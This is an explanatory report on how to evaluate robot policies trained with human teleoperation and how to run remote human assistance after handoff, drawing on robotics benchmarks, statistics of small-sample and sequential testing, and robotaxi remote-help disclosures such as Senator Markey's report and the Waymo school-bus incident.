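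Part of this already exists as open-source software. *RoboLineage* (2026) links each run and its operator events to the decision to use it for training, a frozen copy of the dataset, the code revision and the resulting policy. AI agents review the runs, and in a test on 500 runs, the system let about four of the 194 that experts had rejected into the training data, while a vision-language model working directly from the video let in 31. But the review relies mainly on cameras and robot readings, so somebody still has to report any physical help that the cameras didn't record. An outsider could also compare the log with staff rotas, records of remote connections, and footage from a camera that covers the whole work area.

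Such a detailed log creates a privacy problem. Pathak and Krishna point out that a company honouring a person's removal request has to delete the log and every later copy of the policy after the replay, because they still contain that person's influence. But an auditor may need some of these records. One compromise would be to delete the person's identity and recorded movements but keep the times, control source and outcome, which would still show that somebody had helped.

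## Testing whether the policy can work without its pilot

Even a complete log of a run with human help can't show how the run would have ended without it. To find out, a developer has to run the policy without help and count its failures. The developer has to set the rules for counting runs and failures before the first run, because almost every later decision, such as whether to discard a run in which the table wobbled, is a chance to inflate the score.

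### Counting the runs in which somebody helped

Suppose a robot attempts 100 loads of laundry. It finishes 80 alone and 15 after a takeover, and it fails at the other 5. The company can report 95% success, because customers received 95 folded loads, or 80%, because the robot folded 80 without help. The first figure describes the robot together with its pilots. The second treats every takeover as a failure, although the policy might have finished some of those loads if the pilot had waited. If q is the share of the 15 that it would have finished, its unaided success rate in these runs is

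(80 + 15q) / 100

which lies between 80% and 95%. Nobody knows q, because each takeover ended the attempt that could have shown it. The upper limit also assumes that no pilot touched the five failed loads. If a pilot took over during two of them and made things worse, the policy alone might have finished as many as 97.

The value of q is probably above zero. Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mulligan* that operators correct a policy before it makes an irrecoverable mistake, so some takeovers interrupt runs that would have succeeded. Counting every takeover as a failure therefore inflates the failure rate. Partly for this reason, the team tested its policies in separate runs with no interventions.

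Counting every rescued run as a success can greatly overstate how well a policy works alone. Ankile and colleagues trained a robot arm on three precise tasks: putting a pen in a holder, a nut on a peg, and a rope into two clips. With an operator ready to help, 98% of the training runs succeeded. In the last round of one training campaign on the rope task, the robot and operator together finished all 100 runs, with the operator in control 35% of the time. The policy used in that round had finished only 4 of 50 runs when tested alone from other starting positions.

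Where failure is harmless, a developer can measure q directly. The pilot presses a button when they would have taken over but leaves the robot alone. If 6 of 15 such runs end well, the unaided rate is 86%, and the developer also learns how cautious the pilot is. A pilot can't stand by while a robot drops a glass or swings an arm near a child, so in such work the developer can honestly report only a range, along with all three counts.

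### Fixing the task, the help and the starting positions

Evaluators need a written definition of success because observers can disagree about the same run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table, and put it down so that the cup tipped over. Two of the three researchers present thought the run had failed, and the third thought it had succeeded. They recommend that the person who designed the task write the definition and that somebody else apply it, which exposes gaps in the wording.

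The rule also needs a time limit, since a slow policy can look much worse under a short one. Ankile and colleagues generally set theirs at about three times the length of a typical successful run and kept it fixed. A checklist of stages is also useful because it shows where a policy fails. One of the pancake-making policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake every time and mostly failed when picking it up afterwards.

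The developer then decides what counts as help. The list should cover everything a complete log would record as help, including physical touches and restarts. If a person stops the robot for safety, the run ends and counts as a failure. Putting the objects back between runs is normal in a laboratory, but it also counts as help if nobody will do it at the customer's site.

The version of the policy also has to stay fixed. A developer who tests ten versions and reports the best will usually report one whose score was raised by luck. Ankile and colleagues retested their final policies for the nut task on new starting positions because part of one policy had trained on runs from the original positions.

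The starting arrangement of objects can affect success more than the choice between two policies. Kress-Gazit and colleagues ran each of two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs. Both always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth, so a tester could have made either policy look better by giving it more of the easy starts.

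Testers may place objects where a policy is more likely to succeed without meaning to cheat. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared the results of people who had recorded the training data, people who had only read the instructions, and the policies' developers on two tasks. The developers got better results by moving objects towards places where earlier runs had worked. The people who had only read the instructions got unstable results because they didn't know how much the objects were supposed to vary.

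The remedy was to lay a faint image of a reference scene over the live camera view, and the tester moved the objects until the two matched. Results were more stable with this method than with the experienced testers, and a newcomer could use it. Developers may tune a policy to a fixed set of reference scenes, although Yakefu and colleagues had not seen this happen.

### Hiding which policy is running

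A tester who knows which policy is new may place objects more carefully for it or judge it more leniently. In Ankile and colleagues' procedure, the operator sets up one starting position and runs every policy from it under an anonymous label. The labels change at each new position, and nobody matches them to policies until the session is over. Because every policy runs from each position before the operator sets up the next, changes in lighting or motor temperature affect them all about equally.

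Matched starts also make the statistics stronger, because only starts where the two policies had different outcomes help show which is better. On the pen task, Ankile and colleagues compared ordinary training with their own method, which begins many training runs from starts where the policy has failed before. Over 300 matched starts, their method succeeded where ordinary training failed 78 times, and the reverse happened 43 times. If the methods were equally good, each of these 121 cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

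The headline result needs more caution. The full method, which also learns from failed runs, had a success rate 10 to 34 percentage points higher on the three tasks. The 34-point lead on the pen task is convincing, but the 10-point lead on the nut task comes from 36 successes in 50 against 31, a difference that chance could easily produce.

A company deciding whether to hand control from a pilot to a policy may have only one policy to test. It can still mix in runs of the previous version, or runs in which a pilot drives the robot from the same starting conditions, and have someone grade the videos without knowing which is which. The comparison with the pilot is probably more useful, because the policy will replace the pilot.

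Blind testing at scale is practical. In *The Gaussian Is Enough*, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2026) made 1,250 runs on real two-armed robots, with the policies in random order at each starting position. They tested whether diffusion and similar policies do better when they start from a rough guess at the movement instead of random numbers. This had worked for policies trained from scratch, but it gave almost no benefit when they fine-tuned large pretrained ones.

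### What a small number of runs can support

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of robot arms usually have between 10 and 60 runs. A policy that succeeds in 16 of 20 runs has a measured success rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 94%. There would be only a 2.5% chance of 16 or more successes if the true rate were 56%, and the same chance of 16 or fewer if it were 94%. The interval narrows to 71% to 87% with 80 successes in 100 runs, and to 77% to 82% with 800 in 1,000.

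This uncertainty adds to the accounting problem. In the laundry example, the interval around 80 successes starts at 71%, and the interval around 95 ends at 98%. The 100 loads are therefore consistent with a policy that fails anywhere from 2% to 29% of the time on its own.

Even 300 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate just below 1%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, 1,000 robots that each fold one load a day would spoil ten loads daily. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. At half an hour per load, that is 1,500 robot hours, which is a lot for a laboratory but manageable for a company with a fleet.

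These calculations assume that the test resembles the job and that conditions stay the same. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' shirt-folding policies succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After somebody reorganized the laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same arrangements. At a true success rate of 65%, eight straight failures would happen in about one of every 4,400 sets of eight runs, so something in the room had almost certainly changed what the policy could do. A confidence interval calculated from the first session could not have accounted for that change.

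### Stopping a test early

Robot time is expensive, so testers like to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. With ordinary statistics, this makes false positives more likely. When there is no real improvement, a tester who checks five times during an experiment and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% test will still find one about 14% of the time.

Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. The method in *Beyond Binary Success* works like a bet against the claim that a new policy is no better than the old one. The tester starts with X = 1. After each pair of runs, scored from 0 to 1, the tester updates

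X ← X · [1 + ξ · (new score − old score)]

where ξ is a stake between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier results. The test ends in favour of the new policy when X reaches 20. If the new policy is really no better, X behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair or losing game. The chance that such a gambler ever holds 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anybody looks.

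With a constant stake of 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5. Eight such pairs are enough to decide the test in the new policy's favor. A pair in which only the old policy succeeds halves X, and after one such loss the new policy needs ten wins in total. Pairs with equal scores leave X unchanged.

On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated runs, Snyder and colleagues needed up to 70% fewer runs than with fixed-size tests. Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure reduced the number of runs by up to 50% compared with earlier sequential tests. Both figures are best cases, and two policies of nearly equal quality still take a long time to tell apart. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly when a developer ranks several versions, from one pair for two versions to ten for five. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026)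 reduces the number of runs by up to half by testing undecided pairs more and passing each settled pair's error allowance to the others.

The same kind of bet can test a single policy against a fixed threshold. Suppose the developer wants evidence that the unaided success rate is above 90% and hopes that it is about 97%. Each success multiplies X by 0.97/0.90, or about 1.08, and each failure multiplies it by 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. At a true rate of exactly 90%, these factors average 1, so the bet is fair. Forty successes in a row bring X to 20, and each failure adds about 16 to the number of successes needed to reach it.

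A batch planned in advance would need only 29 runs without a failure, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The sequential test takes 11 more runs if none fail. If the twelfth run fails, however, a developer using the batch has failed the test and can't honestly extend it, while one using the sequential test can continue.

### Laboratories, shared tests, simulation and long shifts

A laboratory trial gives the best control over starting positions and the help a robot receives, but it usually covers a few tasks in one room. Tests shared between institutions cover more tasks and settings. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven institutions choose their own scenes and instructions. A central server assigns each evaluator two unnamed policies, which they run one after the other from closely matched starts. They score each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and say which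 they preferred. The results of the 612 comparisons were closer to those of an exhaustive test of all seven policies on every task than the results of a conventional test with 44 runs per policy were.

A ranking can't settle a handoff, though. The standard model for turning preferences into a ranking gives each policy a strength θ and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

where σ again converts any number into a probability. Adding the same amount to every θ changes none of the predictions, so the preferences are the same whether the best policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. The progress scores contain some of the missing information, but only for the tasks that evaluators happened to choose.

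Reset-free testing reduces human work. In *ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, a vision-language model uses a view of the table to generate a task and a checklist for it. The policy attempts the task, a second model grades the video, and the next task starts from the state the last one left. Low barriers keep the objects within reach. Human work per 100 runs fell from four hours to five minutes, and each station completed 23 runs an hour, compared with 15 by hand.

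Sandhu and colleagues emphasize that the resulting ranking closely matches one from ordinary tests, with a correlation of 0.94 across five policies, but the success rates match much less closely.

| Policy | Success, reset-free | Success, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.4% | 10.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 0.6% | 12.5% |

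Neither column is wrong, because the tasks differed, but a developer with a 10% threshold would pass GR00T N1.6 on one test and reject it on the other. The automatic grader is also biased towards marking items as achieved. It agreed with people on 91% of checklist items, but about a third of the items it marked as achieved had not been achieved. Sandhu and colleagues recommend using the method to screen policies before controlled tests, which seems right.

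Simulation is cheaper still and can repeat a starting position exactly. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 on real robots because simulators don't fully reproduce contact, motor errors and noisy sensors. Simulated results can track real ones fairly well, but how well depends on the robot, its cameras and the kind of contact involved. A high simulated score is a reason to test the policy on a real robot, but it can't replace that test.

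Long shifts at a workplace come closest to the actual job. The robot has to deal with worn grippers, changing light and the mess left by its own last attempt, and nobody picks the starting positions. Ultra's full warehouse shift at 96.4% autonomy was a run of this kind, but the figure is hard to interpret without its unit. The other 3.6% could mean about 17 minutes of human control in an eight-hour shift, or human control on one order in 28. A company also chooses which shift to publish, and one good shift is weak evidence about the next month. The evidence is much stronger if the company announces the run beforehand, publishes every takeover and physical touch, and includes the shifts that went badly.

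### Ruling out a hidden person

RoboArena and RoboChallenge let developers keep the policy on their own computers, so they can enter it without giving away the trained network. Camera images travel over the internet to the developer, and movement commands come back to the robot. The evaluator can't see whether those commands come from a network or from a person with a joystick.

Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that users could make "human-in-the-loop cheating runs" and that RoboChallenge relies on users' integrity. Atreya and colleagues discuss tampering by evaluators in RoboArena but not by developers. A developer could still use a hidden pilot there, but this would be laborious and therefore less likely, because the pilot would have to be ready whenever one of seven laboratories ran a test, often with an unfamiliar scene.

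Video checks address a different kind of cheating, in which a team films 50 attempts and submits the best. *ManipulationNet* (2026) makes this hard by recording each trial with a separate camera, registering the trial on a central server as soon as the software starts, issuing a random one-time code for each submission, and limiting each participant's number of attempts. But a camera pointed at the robot can't show who is sending its commands.

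An evaluator can get some evidence from timing by suddenly moving an object and measuring how soon the commands change. A response within a tenth of a second would be too fast for a person, who needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. A slow response doesn't show whether a person is in control, since many policies are slow and predict a second of movement at a time. The evaluator can also send the same recorded images repeatedly, and a network with fixed random numbers will output the same commands each time. Someone determined to cheat could pass this second test by using the network for the recorded images and a pilot for the live robot.

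The reliable method is to run the policy on a computer that the evaluator controls, with no outside connection. RoboDojo accepts either a packaged policy or a remote server, but requires the code and trained model before it puts a result on its leaderboard. That requirement deters cheating, but somebody still has to rerun the model to confirm that it can produce the score. If a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 runs from its developer's server but only 20 of 50 on the evaluator's machine, the developer needs to explain the difference.

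An inspector at a company demonstration can apply the same principle. If the policy fits on the robot's own computer, as GR00T 2 Turbo does on a Unitree G1, the inspector can disconnect the robot from every network and see whether it still works. If the policy needs a larger computer elsewhere, the inspector also has to check that computer and its connections.

### Why takeovers per hour can mislead

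Takeovers per hour is an attractive measure because a company can collect it during normal work, but it depends on how cautious the operator is, how difficult the work is, and how fast the robot moves, as well as on the policy.

Suppose a robot meets ten awkward garments an hour and would fail on two of them. An operator who waits until failure is certain takes control twice an hour, while one who steps in at every wobble takes control ten times. If the robot moves to a laundry with half as many awkward garments, both rates fall by half, although the policy is the same. Running the robot at half speed has the same effect but also halves the amount of laundry it does.

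Real operators differ too. In Ai and colleagues' mug-hanging experiment, one of the three operators took control for about twice as much of the first round as the others. In the rope task in *Mulligan*, difficulty made the better policy look worse when judged by human control time. Operators controlled the arm for 35% of the last training round in the ordinary campaign and 39% in the one that favoured difficult starts, but the second campaign's policy finished 17 of 50 test runs alone, compared with 4 of 50 for the first.

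Ankile and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing the share of human control by the policy's failure rate in separate tests. They warn that the result still depends on how long each takeover lasts, so it doesn't measure difficulty directly. The correction also requires the policy's unaided success rate, which the takeover figure was supposed to stand in for.

At a single site, with the same work and the same operators, a falling takeover rate is reasonable evidence of progress, especially if the company counts takeovers per finished job, so that slower work doesn't lower the rate. The rate also helps a company plan how many operators it needs, but few companies publish it.

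### Deciding on the handoff and on the way back

The threshold for a handoff should follow from what a failure costs. If a pilot costs P per job and prevents every failure, and an unaided failure costs F, then working without the pilot is cheaper when the unaided success rate s satisfies

(1 − s) · F < P, or s > 1 − P/F

If a pilot costs $2 per load and a spoiled load costs $20, the threshold is 90%. If a failure typically breaks something worth $200, the threshold rises to 99%. Pilots miss some failures, which lowers the threshold somewhat.

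The developer should compare this threshold with the lower end of the confidence interval. A policy that succeeds alone in 95 of 100 loads has a lower limit of about 89%, so it narrowly misses a 90% threshold and needs more runs. For the 99% threshold, 300 runs without a failure are only just enough. The risk of injury has to be handled separately, because no practical test can show that a very rare accident is rare enough. Limits on force and speed have to protect people whether or not the policy works well.

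A handoff should cover only the task, site and version tested. The case of the reorganized laboratory is a good reason to repeat a short test after someone moves a camera, changes the lighting or installs an update.

The developer also has to decide in advance when the pilot returns. Some triggers, such as an injury or a near miss, need no statistics. To detect a gradual decline, the developer can reverse the earlier bet and look for evidence that the success rate has fallen below 90%. If the concern is a drop to 80%, each failure doubles X and each success multiplies it by 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89. Five failures in a row from the start take X past 20, and the pilot returns.

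A long run of successes makes this rule slow to detect a new fault. After 50 straight successes, X is down to about 0.003, and a robot that suddenly broke would have to fail 13 times in a row to set off the alarm. The developer can avoid this by resetting X to 1 every week and after every update, though this causes a few more false alarms. The rule also works only if failures are logged. Once no pilot is watching, the company has to find failures through automatic checks, customer complaints or regular inspections of finished work, and it must still have a pilot available to take the job back.

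## Running the remote help that remains after the handoff

After the handoff, nobody sits at the controls watching every run, so people need another way to find out when the robot needs help. The robot can send a request, monitoring software can raise an alarm, or someone can notice the problem. The person who responds may be covering dozens of other robots and may not know what this one was doing a minute earlier.

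### How a call for help starts

*Advice, not control* (Waymo, 2026) explains that Waymo's remote staff answer specific questions from its driverless cars rather than monitoring them continuously. The car can use or reject the answer. This saves a lot of labour, but it works only if the car can tell when it is unsure. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has no reason to ask for help. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026 because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

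Separate monitoring software, such as *AutoIntervene*, can catch some of these confident mistakes by comparing the current run with the training data. But it can miss a failure that resembles that data, and it can raise a false alarm over a harmless change, such as a new tablecloth. Staff who get too many false alarms also learn to dismiss alarms quickly.

A person can notice problems that no engineer anticipated, but only while watching the robot. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people also tend to step in late, once the robot has stalled. Long shifts make this worse. Ma, He and colleagues (2026) report in *AURA* that continuous human operation of machines moving through cities leads to fatigue and lower efficiency.

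Woowa Brothers, which runs the Korean delivery service Baemin, used to have operators in Seoul watch every delivery robot continuously, and one person could cover two or three. The system now gives operators specific tasks when a robot needs help, and one person can cover more than 20, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. But a company that stops watching loses its main way of discovering failures that neither the robot nor the software reported. It can recover some of that information by having someone review a random sample of runs in which no operator was called.

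### Predicting when a person would step in

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a detector trained to recognize the moments when a person corrected a robot can fail completely as an alarm. The experiments used one arm of a humanoid robot on three precise tasks: stacking trays, stacking cups and putting a marker into a narrow groove. For each task, a person watched about eight to ten runs and nudged the arm with a handheld controller when it needed help.

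One detector learned from the states during these corrections. Another learned from the five time steps before each correction, while the policy was still moving the arm alone. The policy then ran ten times without a person. The detector trained on corrections fired in none of the runs, and the one trained on the preceding time steps fired in all ten.

This is probably because, during a correction, the person has already changed the arm's position. A detector can learn to recognize that change, which never appears when the robot works alone.

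The detector fired in all ten runs, but that doesn't show that it fired at the right time or that every run needed help. On its own, the policy completed 17% to 58% of its test runs, depending on the task. On held-out recordings of the marker task, the better detector caught the start of only 17 of 36 corrections. Averaged over its sensitivity settings, about 14% of the moments it flagged came just before a correction, compared with 3.7% for random flags.

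That was good enough for the detector's purpose, which is to switch on a small module that adjusts the arm's movement. A false alarm in this system causes only a small, unneeded adjustment. The complete system raised the number of successes from 12 to 27 in 36 runs.

It is harder to use the detector to call a remote person. At 50 steps a second, five time steps last a tenth of a second, too short for somebody to open a camera feed. A useful alarm would have to predict trouble several seconds ahead, when there is probably less evidence of it. Singh and colleagues also warn that the detector may vary with how its operator decides when to intervene. If that operator tended to wait before intervening, the alarm will call too late for everyone who relies on it afterward.

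### What seven driverless-car companies disclosed

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts produced the most detailed public comparison of remote help so far. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published on 31 March, summarizes their answers. All seven companies refused to say how often remote staff intervene.

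The companies were more open about who the staff are and what they can do. Waymo was the only company with staff overseas. Half of its remote workforce is in the Philippines, and these workers need a local driver's licence but not a US one. Tesla said its staff can take over a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 mph. Most of the others stressed that their staff give advice and do not drive. Waymo has a tool that would let some US staff move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, but it told Markey that nobody had used it outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

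The companies also gave very different figures for connection delay. A dash means that Markey's report has no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

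Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance, which is what most of these companies provide. At 10 mph a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 ms. Delay therefore matters most for Tesla, which gave no figure. When a remote worker answers a yes-or-no question about a stopped car, an extra tenth of a second each way is small compared with the seconds the worker needs to look and answer. The stronger objection to Waymo's overseas staff is that they may know less about American road rules, though Waymo says it trains them on local rules.

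Waymo's other figures imply an upper limit on how much help its agents give. On 17 February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, or at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. According to The Verge, Waymo told Markey that these exchanges "typically last only seconds". If they average 15 seconds and agents are busy half the time, each ride involves three or four exchanges. If agents are busy only 5% of the time, there is about one exchange for every three rides. The published figures are compatible with both rates, which would mean very different levels of autonomy.

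Even an exact number of requests would need a definition of what counts as a request. According to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive*, Waymo also wrote in its letter that the car resolves most requests before a person responds. Markey's February letter notes that a former Waymo operator said in 2021 that he had to intervene around 30 times a day, but that Waymo reported only 21 disengagements for all of 2020. The operator and the company may have been counting different things.

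### The Waymo that passed a school bus

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why this is hard to guarantee.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. These are preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

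In his report, Markey asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The NTSB places the agent in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing did not cause this mistake. The board has not yet explained why the agent answered "No". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since begun investigating another Waymo that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

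A car asks when it is uncertain, and that is when it has the least reason to reject the answer. Suppose the car thinks there is a 60% chance that the bus's signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.6 × 0.01) / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%

After a "No", the car's estimated probability for the signals would stay above 50% only if it had started above 99%, and in that case the car would have had little reason to request help. The ability to reject advice therefore protects mainly against answers that contradict clear sensor data.

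The remaining 1.5% chance is too high when children may be crossing, and waiting causes only a short delay. One remedy is to require a second agent to agree before the car passes a possible school bus. If the two agents' mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.015%. The real gain would be smaller because two people looking at the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake. The car can also keep checking after the answer arrives and stop again if the signals become clearer.

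### How many people a fleet needs

Suppose a company runs 100 robots. Each asks for help three times an hour, and each request takes one minute of a person's time, including the time needed to understand the situation. The average amount of work is

100 × 3 × 1/60 = 5 people

Five people would not be enough. Requests come in clusters, and staff can't save up a quiet minute for a busy one. A formula developed for telephone exchanges, known as Erlang C, gives the share of requests that have to wait. If a is the average work and c the number of people on duty, then

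P(wait) = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) · c/(c − a)

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently of each other and that most are short while a few are long. For the 100 robots it gives:

| People on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 6 | 59% | 35 seconds |
| 7 | 32% | 10 seconds |
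| 8 | 17% | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 4% | Under 1 second |

To answer five out of six requests immediately, the company needs eight people, or one for every 12.5 robots. A company with 20 such robots would need three people for similar service, or about one for every seven robots. A large shared team is therefore cheaper per robot, although its members know each site less well.

When a better policy reduces requests for help, the number of staff needed falls by a smaller proportion. *From Imitation to Alignment* reports that fine-tuning a sidewalk robot's policy on human interventions cut its real-world intervention rate by 40%. In this example, a 40% cut in requests would reduce the average workload from enough to occupy five people to enough for three, but the company would still need six people on duty to keep the share of requests that wait below 17%.

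It can also save staff time by helping people understand each request faster. The corrections on Isaac 0 last 5 to 10 seconds, and a person who has just switched from another robot could easily spend longer working out which garment is stuck and why. If a request takes 20 seconds to understand and 10 to fix, halving the time to understand it saves a third of the total. A short replay of the moments before the request, with a note of what the robot was trying to do, would probably help. A narrow question, like the yes-or-no one Waymo's agent answered in the school-bus case, is faster still but can leave out information.

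The known staffing ratios are hard to compare, partly because companies measure help in different ways.

| Fleet | Robots per person on duty | Published measure of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | None |
| Baemin, late 2026 | More than 20 | 99.2% of distance without human help |
| Telexistence shop robots | Up to 50 | People step in about 4% of the time |

Waymo's ratio counts every vehicle in the fleet, including those parked or charging. The fleet has since grown by half, so the ratio may have changed.

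Baemin's 99.2% is a share of distance, so it can understate the human contribution, because a robot that waits five minutes at a kerb for an operator adds no distance. The ratio of one operator to 20 robots is more informative. For the operator to be free for nine out of ten requests, the 20 robots together can use only six minutes of help per hour, or 18 seconds each. Baemin's robots may need that little, or they may sometimes have to wait. Lee also reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level.

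Figures from the American company Serve Robotics are less useful. Serve said in December 2026 that a new navigation model had cut supervisor interventions by a third (Rojas, 2026, *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*). But BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery, not the robot* notes that the public record gives neither Serve's rate of remote assistance nor its ratio of supervisors to active robots, so the reduction doesn't show how often supervisors still intervene.

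The shop robots are a closer match for robot arms in homes and factories. They restock shelves in the back rooms of more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. About 60 people in Manila monitor and control the robots around the clock, and when a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset to help recover it, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, which quotes the news site Rest of World. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* reports up to 50 robots per operator. The 4% figure comes from Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*.

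These two numbers conflict if both are taken at face value. If 50 robots each needed a person 4% of the time, they would need two people at once. The 4% may instead be a share of items or tasks, or the robots may stand idle for much of the day. In 2022, eeNews Europe's *Robot shelf stackers roll out in Japan* reported a claim by the robots' maker, Telexistence, that more than 98% of restocking was automatic. That figure appears to be a share of restocking attempts. Without a common unit, it is impossible to tell whether the robots have needed more help since then.

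### Staying in practice

Operators can still get enough practice as intervention rates fall. Baemin's robots need about an eighth as many interventions per delivery as they did at the start, but each operator covers seven to ten times as many robots, and each robot now travels much further per month. An operator therefore probably handles at least as many interventions as before, though the cases have probably become harder because software usually learns the easy ones first.

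Practice is a bigger problem for rare emergencies. Waymo's staff have never used the 2 mph tool on a real job, so the first person to need it will have only training to rely on. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica in January, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Agents get little practice at this during ordinary work. Handling a crash also takes longer than answering a question about traffic, so a single crash can keep one agent from other work for some time.

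A company can slow operators' loss of skill by giving them simulated emergencies during normal shifts. It can also mix in old requests with known answers, such as recorded images of school buses, and measure how often each operator gets them right. These tests would replace the assumed accuracy in the school-bus calculation with a measured one. Operators of robot arms can stay used to the controls by making some of the company's new training demonstrations.

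### When nobody answers

The Erlang formula fails when many robots request help for the same reason. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests delayed responses and added to congestion, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo acknowledged at a later hearing that the surge also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, according to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority.

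If all 100 robots in the staffing example asked for help at once, eight people would need more than 12 minutes to answer them all. On a normal day, the same team answers five out of six requests immediately. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who wrote about the school-bus investigation, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars.

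Companies told Markey that a car that can't reach its remote staff in time is often designed to enter a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling off the road. This works well for one car on a quiet street. But Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Waymo eventually had its fleet pull over and park, and sent the cars back to their depots in waves.

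Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Answering a shared question once for the whole fleet is cheaper. Waymo's later software update, which Smart Cities Dive describes, gives its cars more information about regional power cuts, so fewer of them should need to request help at each dark traffic light. California took a different approach with SB 1246. CalMatters summarizes a version of the bill that would require manufacturers to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. The bill became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). Extra communications capacity won't shorten a queue if too few people are available to answer.

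### Robots in homes and factories

Robots in homes and factories can also all need help at once. A faulty update could stop every robot in a fleet within an hour, and household robots may be busiest on the same weekend mornings. A company with only enough operators for average demand will then leave its customers waiting. It should test in advance how its robots behave during a long wait by switching off the remote service for an hour.

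Advice is less useful to a robot arm than to a car, because a car can usually act on the advice alone. A robot that has failed three times to pick up a sock may need somebody to move its hand, so a larger share of the help has to be direct control, and delay matters more. If the hand moves at 20 centimetres a second, the connection takes 250 ms each way and the pilot needs another 250 ms to react, the hand will travel 15 centimetres past the point of contact before the pilot can stop it. Force limits and an automatic stop therefore have to run on the robot itself, even while a person is in control.

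Stopping is also more complicated for a robot that handles objects. A robot in a fenced factory cell can usually freeze, and the main consequence is a stopped production line. In a home, a robot may be holding a hot pan or blocking a doorway, and a humanoid that cuts power to its legs will fall over. The developer has to choose a safe way to stop at each stage of each task, such as putting the pan on the nearest clear, heat-resistant surface, and the robot has to be able to carry it out without a connection.

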